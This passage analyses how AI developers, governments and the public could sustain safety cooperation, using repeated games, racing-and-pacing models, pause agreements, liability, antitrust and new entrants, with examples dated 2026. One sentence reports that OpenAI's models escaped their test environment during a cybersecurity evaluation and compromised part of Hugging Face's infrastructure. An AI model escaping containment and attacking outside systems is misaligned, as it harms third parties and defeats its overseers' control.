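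The two calculations differ because Gan's regulator has already set a budget for customers' losses. Learning more about how productive safety research is does not change which compute splits fit within that budget, and barely changes which of them is best. In the running example, the same knowledge changes how much the group should sacrifice. Gan's finding therefore supports committing early to a compute split within an agreed budget, but not fixing the budget permanently.

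An escape clause can preserve some flexibility while discouraging developers from using it. The evaluation group METR, which developed the idea of scaling policies with Karnofsky in 2023, suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if rivals posed an unacceptable danger. The developer would first have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers this wording too strong, because the evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time. A developer could instead publish what it does not know and let outside reviewers judge whether that justifies a change.

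A notice period would make it harder to revise a pledge just as it comes due. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a revision no later than the day the revision takes effect, so the public may get no warning. In the running example, cancellations would need five years' notice to protect the year-10 tests, which is more than three times the length of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario. A notice period long enough to stop the reversal could therefore also prevent a developer from correcting a mistake in time.

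## Enforcing contributions when some actors are impatient

An agreement can hold without a court if all participants expect to lose more by breaking it than they would gain. The gain from cheating usually comes immediately and the loss later, so the least patient participant is the most likely to cheat.

### A repeated contribution game

Suppose that the developers, the government and the public can each contribute one unit a year to shared safety work, and that every unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each of the three. If all contribute, each gets back 1.2 units, a net gain of 0.2 a year. An actor that keeps its unit while the other two contribute gains 0.8.

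The three agree that if anyone fails to contribute, all contributions end for good. A cheat then gains 0.8 this year and nothing afterwards. An honest actor gains 0.2 every year, which is worth 0.2 / (1 − δ) today. Contributing pays if that is at least 0.8, so δ must be at least 0.75. For n actors and a return of m to each actor per unit, the condition is

δ ≥ (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m)

All three actors pass, although the developers, with a factor of 0.80, pass only narrowly.

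This calculation assumes that the others notice cheating within a year. If it takes them two years, an actor that cheats collects 0.8 in each of those years, and the test becomes δ² ≥ 0.75. The value of δ² is 0.90 for the government and 0.96 for the public, but only 0.64 for the developers, who therefore fail the test. The other two would lose by continuing alone, because each would contribute 1 unit and get back only 0.8. They stop as well, although both are patient enough to keep the original bargain.

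If discovering cheating takes T years, an actor will contribute only if δ^T ≥ 0.75. The developers will therefore contribute only if the others can discover cheating within about 15 months. The government would still contribute if discovery took five and a half years, and the public would if it took 14 years. Faster inspection can therefore make up for a lack of patience.

Asking the developers for less also works. Suppose they owe x units a year while the others still owe 1. Honest developers gain 0.8 − 0.6x a year, while cheating for two years is worth as much to them as a steady gain of 0.8 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.288 a year. They therefore comply if x is at most 0.85. The government and the public still gain 0.14 a year each, which is enough to keep both honest. The collapse in the two-year case therefore depends on an all-or-nothing rule.

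*On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation* (Haag and Lagunoff, 2002) studies this kind of partial cooperation. In its two-player example, if one player is patient enough to cooperate fully, the other cooperates at a rate equal to its discount factor divided by the threshold for full cooperation. The same rule gives the developers' 0.85 (0.64 / 0.75).

They also prove that the highest average level of cooperation generally falls when patience varies more within a group but its average stays the same. In the example, three actors who all had the average factor of 0.91 would contribute in full despite the two-year delay, whereas the actual group reaches 95% of full contributions. By contrast, more varied patience raised investment under the time-consistent social optimum. The planner there could make up for one actor's impatience with another's patience, but a voluntary agreement has to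 satisfy each actor separately.

### Trading benefits over time

Folk theorems describe which outcomes repeated dealings can sustain when the players are patient enough. With equal discount factors, these include almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that two players with unequal patience can both gain by trading benefits across time, which makes more outcomes possible. They also show that the players cannot sustain all of these trades, however patient both players are.

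Suppose the developers and the public share a benefit of 1 unit a year. An even split gives each of them 0.5 a year. If the developers instead take everything for the first four years and the public takes everything afterwards, the outcome is as good for the developers as getting 0.59 every year, and as good for the public as getting 0.92 every year.

From year five, the developers will leave if they can secure even 0.1 a year by doing so, because they have already had all their benefits. The plan becomes sustainable if they keep slightly more than 0.1 a year from then on. That is worth a steady 0.63 to them and leaves the public with 0.83, so both still do much better than under an even split.

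This repair follows the rule that each player's remaining benefits must always be worth at least what it could secure alone. *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) proves that groups of any size can sustain outcomes in which every player's remaining benefits always exceed this minimum, provided that no two players have equivalent interests over the whole game. This difference in interests lets the group punish one player without punishing another in the same way.

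The commitment plan can fail this test when it divides private benefits such as compute, because developers who own the machines could get more by leaving than the small share the plan eventually gives them.

In practice, the actors may see only the results of one another's actions. *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* (Sugaya, 2015) extends the theorem to this case. It mainly requires that the public evidence help show which of any two actors is more likely to have cheated. The group can then shift future benefits from the more likely cheater to the other actor, instead of punishing everyone and wasting the gains from cooperation. A joint safety fund that published only its total progress would not meet this requirement, because a shortfall could be anyone's fault.

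These theorems describe what happens as all discount factors approach 1 while the ratios between the players' discount rates stay fixed. The developers' discount factor is 0.80 per year, or 0.98 per month. A group that can check contributions and respond every month is therefore much closer to the theorems' conditions than one that meets once a year.

People make such trades, at least in simple settings. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had 204 participants at Princeton play repeated games in pairs. In each round, the two players could agree on which of them got 6 points and which got 1. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers created impatience by giving each player a fixed chance that later rounds would still count.

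When that chance was 30% for one player and 90% for the other, the impatient player took the 6 points for the first two or three rounds in nearly all games, and the patient player took them afterwards. The combined payoff is highest if they switch after two rounds. However, the players could talk before each game, and neither could gain in any round by breaking the agreement alone. Safety contributions are harder to sustain because an actor gains immediately by withholding them.

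### Racing and restraint between two companies

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* applies the same reasoning to companies that choose how fast to develop AI. Each of two companies picks a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

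Under the racing strategy, both companies always develop at full speed. Under the strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a company that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with safety, both advance at the speed of safety. If they start too far ahead of safety, waiting is not worthwhile and they race even under pacing.

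Suppose a company's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate b as its rival's capability grows. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
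| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both companies get if they race together instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, each company prefers to race even if the other is willing to hold back. The upper limit is the growth one company gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than that, a company does better by slowing down even if its rival never does.

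Between the limits, both companies prefer that both slow down, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of the paper's examples, companies that start tied each get 0.400 per unit of current profit if both slow down and 0.345 if both race. A company with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too.

Patient companies are more likely to hold back if the danger grows during a race. To see the size of the effect, suppose that safety advances at half the companies' top speed, that a year of full-speed development raises a company's own profits by about 5% and lowers its rival's by about 4%, and that each year of racing adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly hazard. The limits are then 0.5% and 2.5%.

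| Both companies as patient as | Effective hazard | What can last | Longest concealment that pacing survives, if the hazard is a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers (0.80) | 1.1% | Racing or pacing | 1.3 years |
| The government (0.95) | 2.8% | Pacing only | 5.9 years |
| The public (0.98) | 3.6% | Pacing only | 16.5 years |

Two companies as impatient as the developers could therefore still hold back, but only if each expected the other to do so. The model gives both companies the same discount rate. If their rates differed, restraint would probably depend on the less patient company, as in the contribution game.

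The last column concerns hidden capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that deploy each new AI system some time after developing it. Until deployment, the system earns no money and rivals cannot see it, so a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, a threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing only if this delay is short enough. At low risk pacing fails whatever the delay, and at high risk it can survive any delay. Racing always remains possible in this version of the model, even at high risk.

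Patience therefore matters even when the danger does not grow during a race. With a constant hazard of 1%, all the companies in the table could settle into either racing or pacing if they could see each other's work. But if they could conceal their work for a year and a half, restraint would become impossible between the two least patient companies, though it would remain possible between the others. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside them.

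### An agreement between two countries

Governments face the same problem with foreign rivals. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The two agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart its own capability research before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available for this the response window.

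The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause. It learns from the leader's methods while it is behind, so its progress slows as the gap closes. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would have more compute and close the same gap sooner.

The value of the agreement to each country depends on what both do. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each and a race 1.0. A country that breaks out without an answer from the other gets 3.2, while the one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Monitoring produces proof of cheating at random times, and more intensive monitoring makes an early finding likelier. A cheat that the other country catches in time gets the race payoff of 1.0, so compliance pays if

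2.5 ≥ 1.0 × chance of being caught + 3.2 × chance of escaping

The chance of being caught within the window has to be at least 32% to deter cheating. This threshold is low because cheating raises a country's payoff by only 0.7 if it succeeds but lowers it by 1.5 if it fails. At 32%, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times out of three.

Each country gains 1.5 from restraint compared with a race, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. As the window shrinks, countries must monitor more intensively to have a 32% chance of detection, and eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from restraint.

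| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Does the agreement still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The two sides break even when the window is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8. After that, the pause is scheduled to end before a country that cheats could catch up, so this calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

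Slow reactions also shorten the agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. It falls by the same amount if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. The countries could lengthen the agreement by committing to match each other's safety research and verify it. This makes restraint safer, so both have more to lose from a breach. Gan estimates that cooperation would then last until month 25.5 if the extra inspections added nothing to the cost of monitoring. A 27% increase in that cost would eliminate the extension.

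An agreement is harder when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower, if six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. The two could not begin to cooperate at the standard monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

The dates depend heavily on the payoffs, which Gan assumed. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first. A breach is therefore as tempting as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

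The assumed risks are also lower than those in the takeoff scenario, where a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to restart would not deter it. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. At the standard monitoring cost, cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

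How much a pause would reduce risk depends on what happens afterwards. A 24-month joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff. If the danger lasts until the follower also completes its less careful programme, the probability with the pause is 79%.

Gan leaves discounting out of the main calculation but notes that discounting would make a late discovery less of a deterrent and so require more monitoring. An impatient government would therefore reach the limit before month 18.9.

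### Paying the impatient to take part

The patient actors can pay the impatient ones to contribute instead of threatening them. In the contribution game with a two-year delay, the developers would contribute in full if they received 0.14 units a year until the others caught them cheating. If the government and the public split this payment, each still gains 0.13 units a year, compared with nothing if the agreement collapses. Each would gain slightly more, 0.14, by letting the developers contribute 85%, but the payment keeps safety work at its full level.

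Drugeon and Wigniolle show how a government could use taxes and subsidies to reproduce the time-consistent social optimum when actors decide for themselves how much to save. Each actor owns part of the stock, and the government lets actor i keep a fraction δ̄/δ_i of its holding and the return on it, where δ̄ is the effective discount factor. A fraction above 1 is a subsidy, and one below 1 is a tax. With δ̄ = 0.915, the running example gives the following.

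| Actor | Fraction kept (δ̄/δ_i) | Return before tax or subsidy | Return after it | Return at which the actor is content to hold its savings steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1.14 | 9.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Government | 0.96 | 9.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Public | 0.93 | 9.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The scheme works because the last two columns match. Without the scheme, the developers would reduce their holdings at a return of 9.2%, while the public would keep adding to its own.

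The scheme also needs one-off transfers at the start, which the government finances by borrowing. In the long run all three actors consume the same amount, but the public holds 68% of the wealth, the government 26% and the developers 6%. The taxes raise more than the subsidies cost, and the difference pays the interest on the debt.

These rates correct only for differences in patience. They assume that owners receive the full return on what they save, whereas contributors to safety knowledge share the return with everyone. In the contribution game, a 14% subsidy would raise the developers' return on a unit they contribute from 0.40 to 0.46, still far below the unit's cost. A real scheme would need a further payment to offset free-riding.

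Many people would also find it unfair for the public to pay companies to care about a danger the companies create, and for the least far-sighted actor to get the best terms. This would reverse the usual principle that those who cause a risk should bear its cost.

Tax and subsidy rates determine whether each actor wants to save more, and one-off transfers can be set separately to change who ends up richer. For example, a government could charge developers a large fixed fee for a licence and then subsidise each unit of safety work they do. The developers could pay more than they receive overall and still have a reason to contribute. This works only if they cannot avoid the fee by moving elsewhere. Any scheme that pays more to impatient actors also gives everyone a reason to pretend to be impatient.

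Payments can also go from the impatient actor to the patient one. In *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Fong and Surti (2009) study two players who can pay each other but have no government to tax them. When both are sufficiently patient, the best self-enforcing arrangements have the less patient player make repeated payments to the more patient one. If their patience differs enough, the best arrangement may combine these payments with only partial cooperation. A likely reason is the trade over time described above, in which the impatient player benefits early and pays later. For AI safety, this would mean helping developers with the initial cost of an evaluation programme and collecting fees from them once it is running.

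### What the law could compel in late 2026

A legal penalty can replace the threat to end cooperation, a punishment that hurts everyone. In the contribution game with a two-year delay, cheating is worth 1.44 units to the developers and contributing honestly is worth 1.00. A fine of 0.69 units on discovery, about two thirds of a year's contribution, would remove the advantage of cheating. If the authorities imposed the fine only half the time, it would have to be twice as large.

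American law in late 2026 did more to expose cheating than to require contributions. In a June essay, Amodei lists three state transparency laws that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and system cards, which evaluate each model's abilities and dangers.

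Such documents make it easier to notice when a company abandons its own rules. They reveal less about the hidden progress that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless they also cover unreleased AI models. Requiring a company to describe its safety work also doesn't require it to do a certain amount of that work.

Accident reporting rules matter for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported this to the European Union's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. OpenAI's report does not prove that European law would have forced a reluctant company to report.

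Anthropic has called for stronger rules. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, hire external evaluators, continuously disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government. In a June essay, Amodei compares this approach to the regulation of aircraft, which must pass technical tests.

Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

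Resident evaluators could shorten the delay in detecting cheating, which is what impatient actors need most in all the models above. The power to block training would make the penalty for a breach immediate, so even an impatient company would not discount it. The waiting period would give inspectors time to act before a hidden advance led to the next one. But none of these measures would set a minimum level of safety investment, so a company could comply with all of them and still contribute little to the shared safety stock.

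Their prospects were uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but Trump was still president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but warned that divided government left the scope and timing of any law unclear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought the states might move faster.

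The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

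A single national rule is easier to enforce, but if Congress later weakened it, nothing would replace it. If states can keep stricter laws, a change of government in Washington would remove only part of the protection.

### Antitrust limits on private agreements

Developers could also try to enforce contributions among themselves by contract. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply. An agreement to slow the release of better models can look like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety.

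On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Public statements can therefore bring legal costs, whatever the court decides.

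Some legislators had tried to create an antitrust exemption, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), published the day before the subscribers sued. The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As that headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competition.

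That suspicion has some economic basis, because a joint slowdown could raise profits as well as safety, and the companies would have no reason to separate the two aims. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The companies may not need an exemption for much of the work in the running example. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, though they differ in their degree of protection and oversight. Sharing tests or paying for a joint evaluation team restricts competition much less than agreeing on a speed limit, so companies can arrange these contributions privately more easily than the restraint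 that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

An exemption would let the companies make an agreement, but they would still have to detect and penalize cheating, and the least patient of them would still have the most reason to cheat. A law requiring every developer to contribute could deal with both problems without an agreement among the companies.

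## New entrants and the stability of the agreement

A law can oblige every developer in one country to contribute to shared safety work, but it can't bind developers abroad. A private agreement doesn't bind companies founded after it is signed. A newcomer may make the group less patient on average, give existing companies another rival to race against, or benefit from safety work that others pay for.

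### How a newcomer changes the investment share

Suppose a start-up with a discount factor of 0.60 enters the running example. A company as patient as the public would discount the future this heavily if it saw a 39% chance each year of going out of business. With α = 0.5, the start-up would invest 30% of the yield if it decided alone. The table shows the effect of this and other newcomers, assuming that a newcomer to the agreement gets the same weight as each of the other three actors.

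| Newcomer's discount factor | Time-consistent social optimum | Each actor draws for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 45.8% | 21.5% |
| 0.60 | 42.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.80, like the developers | 44.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.98, like the public | 46.6% | 17.6% |

Under the agreement, an impatient newcomer lowers investment and a patient one raises it. Without an agreement, every newcomer lowers investment, because one more actor draws on the same stock. More than half of the fall from 21.5% to 14.3% would happen even if the start-up were as patient as the public.

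If the start-up joins the agreement, the safety stock eventually settles 14% lower, or 31% lower at α = 0.9. The group doesn't need to adjust before the start-up arrives, because with logarithmic utility today's best share does not depend on later shares. It does need to if a larger stock attracts newcomers, for example because published safety methods also make it cheaper to build a capable model.

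### Whether newcomers should count equally

Giving every new company equal weight is hard to defend. The people who own the start-up, work for it or buy from it are mostly members of the public, so the planner already counts their welfare. Equal weighting is also open to manipulation. If the developers registered as two companies with equal weight, the investment share would fall to 44.4%, and ten start-ups with a factor of 0.60 would lower it to 34.4%. If the developers and the start-up instead split the developers' existing one-third weight, the investment share would stay at 44.6%.

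The yearly vote has the same weakness. One impatient start-up would split the voters two against two on any share between 40% and 47.5%. A second would make the developers the median voter and reduce investment to 40%.

However, denying the start-up any weight doesn't protect the stock if the start-up can still draw on it. If the original three keep cooperating while the start-up takes as much as it wants, investment falls to 22.1%, barely more than the three would manage without cooperating. The start-up would then get 52% of the yield, compared with 14% as an equal member, so equal weight would not persuade it to join. The joint evaluation team can prevent this by refusing to work for outsiders. It can't stop outsiders from using published tests, but their use of the tests leaves no less for anyone else.

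### Why more companies race faster

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the finish. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

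When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and the winner causes one 60% of the time. Winning is then worth −20 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100). Losing to an equally careless rival is worth −60, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe without the chance to benefit from success. Each company therefore prefers racing to dropping out, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

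The critical number also affects whether extra resources make companies safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, some of those resources can go into safety and lower the risk. In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them.

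Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new government project that puts safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly because private companies would respond by becoming more cautious. However, such a project is itself a long-term commitment, and it would become another competitor in the race if a later government decided that it wanted to win.

Gan also finds that entry speeds up the race. In the racing model, each additional company brings its own compute instead of sharing a fixed total. The second column below shows how much total hazard a month would have to avoid for companies to stop speeding up.

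| Number of companies | Required value of a month | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

Entry and impatience reinforce each other here. If the companies discounted the future at 1.86% a month, like the developers in the running example, discounting and ignored harm would account for 5.6 percentage points of the required value with three companies and 7.4 with four.

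These figures assume that a newcomer adds no danger when all companies go at the same speed. If each company adds a fixed hazard, a fourth or fifth can make the others slow down a little, but the total risk still rises. Gan's newcomers also start level with the leaders and have as much compute, so a small start-up would have less effect than the table suggests.

A crowded field also makes one company's restraint less useful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with a company's other value. Otherwise, they speed up. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that other value, and with four, more than eight times.

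In Gan's main case of three companies, larger cuts do make rivals slow down slightly. If one company reduces its research share from 50% to 10%, the other two reduce theirs only to 46%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 68%. The same cut by all three would lower it to 52%.

### What full publication would change

If every company published its capability findings at once, Gan's companies would slow down without any rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. Each company's research would also move all the others forward, so each company would have to count all the danger its research adds. The average research share would fall to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule, compared with 0.33% if the contest alone disappeared. Impatient companies would still go faster than patient ones.

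In practice, a company that publishes after a delay keeps its lead in the meantime, and research that it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. Publication also helps foreign rivals, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

Most "open source" AI is even further from full publication. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that the term mainly refers to open weights, meaning that developers release the finished model's parameters for anyone to download and run. This doesn't reveal all the research behind the model. Open weights therefore make it easier for newcomers to catch up, but the developers who release them can still race in private.

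### Why outsiders may prefer to stay outside

In the earlier contribution game, each unit an actor contributes returns 0.4 units to every actor. The table adds a fourth actor who benefits in the same way.

| Contributors | Yearly gain of each contributor | Yearly gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | – |

The newcomer would gain 0.6 by joining and 1.2 by staying out. The three founders could threaten to stop contributing unless it joins, but each would lose 0.2 a year by carrying out the threat, and the newcomer knows this. An agreement among three holds only because the other two would stop contributing if one left. If the newcomer did join, one of the founders would then have the same reason to leave.

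This is a small case of a problem economists know from environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that agreements without an outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains that patience doesn't solve this, because a threat works only if the remaining members, acting together, would want to carry it out.

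If each contributed unit returns m to every actor, full cooperation among N actors in this model requires (N − 1) × m to be at most 1. Each member's net gain per unit contributed, N × m − 1, is then at most m. This limit shrinks as the group grows. With 200 actors, m can be no more than about 0.005, so nobody gains more than about half a percent of what they contribute.

Barrett also concludes that keeping countries in an agreement is harder than making them keep their promises, because a punishment strong enough to stop them from leaving is also strong enough to stop them from cheating. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such deterrent.

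### How an agreement can attract more members

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, show that leaving something out of a treaty can attract more members. In the model, which Harstad sets out in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, countries can reduce pollution by using less energy or by investing in clean technology. If a treaty fixes both emissions and investment, at most three countries join, however patient they are.

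If the treaty fixes only emissions, a country with more clean technology will have to cut emissions further under the next treaty, so countries invest too little when a treaty is about to expire. They can avoid this by signing a permanent treaty. But if an expected member stays out, the others may sign for just one period while they wait for it to return, and they invest little in the meantime. The absent country suffers from the extra pollution, which gives it a reason to join.

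The limits in this version depend heavily on how patient the countries are. If the costs of clean technology and of using less energy rise equally steeply, Harstad's formula gives the following limits for countries with the same annual discount factor.

| Discount factor | Largest stable agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 countries |
| 0.80 | 11 countries |
| 0.95 | 41 countries |
| 0.98 | 101 countries |

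The members must be free to choose the treaty's length after they know who has joined. If the length is fixed in advance, the limit goes back to three.

An AI agreement along the same lines would limit something measurable, such as compute for capability research, and leave safety research to each developer. This would be almost the opposite of agreeing on an investment share. It would also depend on developers fearing that better safety methods will lead to stricter demands later.

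The fear of a short agreement may be weak. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a technology that countries can install quickly, and find that large agreements are again impossible if the technology is cheap enough. Developers who could meet a limit with quick fixes, such as filters on a model's answers, would have little reason to fear a short agreement.

Other models allow for larger agreements. Karp and Simon (2012) show that the pessimistic result about membership depends on the cost and benefit functions used in earlier papers, and that large agreements can be stable even when the potential gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, study an agreement that builds up a stock of a public good, as shared safety investment does. When members cooperate only partially, a small agreement can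 grow over time. However, broad agreements tend to require less of their members and end sooner than narrow ones.

An agreement among AI developers differs from a treaty in ways that could make cooperation both easier and harder. Barrett points out that companies can enforce a legal contract in court, which countries generally can't. There are also few leading developers, and *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, predicts that cooperation will achieve much more among a few countries than among many. It cites the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. But treaty models start with a fixed list of countries, whereas anyone with enough money and talent can found an AI company. If an agreement slows the leaders, it also makes founding a new company more attractive.

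### How close the newcomers are

By late 2026, the most likely outsiders were developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The AI newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models and far more providers of open ones. None of the Chinese developers had signed the White House Accord.

The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) reported that several Chinese companies released five strong models in eight weeks that summer. An analyst quoted in the article saw "a repeatable system" for producing them. One complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such price gaps make it harder for members of an agreement to pass the cost of safety work on to customers.

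Estimates of how far the newcomers trail the leaders vary with the date and the test. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models have lagged the leaders by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests.

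The gap may have widened since then. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against copying a model's behaviour could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 47 on a broad index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

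Even nine months is short compared with the agreements in the earlier sections. In Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up with a leader that has paused. A multi-year slowdown among the current leaders would therefore need to include these developers, or the leaders would at least need to keep pace with them.

### Entry rules and the charge of protecting incumbents

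A government could require a licence to develop the most capable models. If it issued only a few licences, the holders would earn higher profits and have less reason to keep improving, whereas newcomers could still compete if it licensed anyone who met the same safety standard. Gan's results favour licensing anyone who meets the standard. Going from three companies to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, but a common rule that delays all three by at most a year lowers it to 47%.

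Compute thresholds, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, spare small companies the cost of a licence. But efficient newcomers may approach the leaders' abilities while staying below a threshold, and modifying a released model takes far less compute than training one. AISI warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. A threshold for open models would therefore need to account for abilities measured before release.

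Joining fees could make newcomers pay for the stock that others have built, but a single payment would burden the least patient companies most. A fee of 1 unit on entry is equivalent to 0.40 units a year for the start-up with a discount factor of 0.60, but only 0.02 units a year for an actor as patient as the public. The fee would keep out the least patient companies, which would then benefit without contributing. Yearly dues in proportion to compute would avoid this and would cost small companies less.

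Members could also reserve some benefits for themselves. In the contribution game with four actors, they would have to withhold half of what an outsider gains before joining became the better choice. Evaluators' time, access to chips and certification that customers require are better things to withhold than safety methods, because a developer that goes ahead without those methods endangers everyone. American chip controls suggest that withholding chips can slow a developer, but they don't encourage anyone to join a safety agreement, because a careful Chinese company faces the same restrictions as a careless one.

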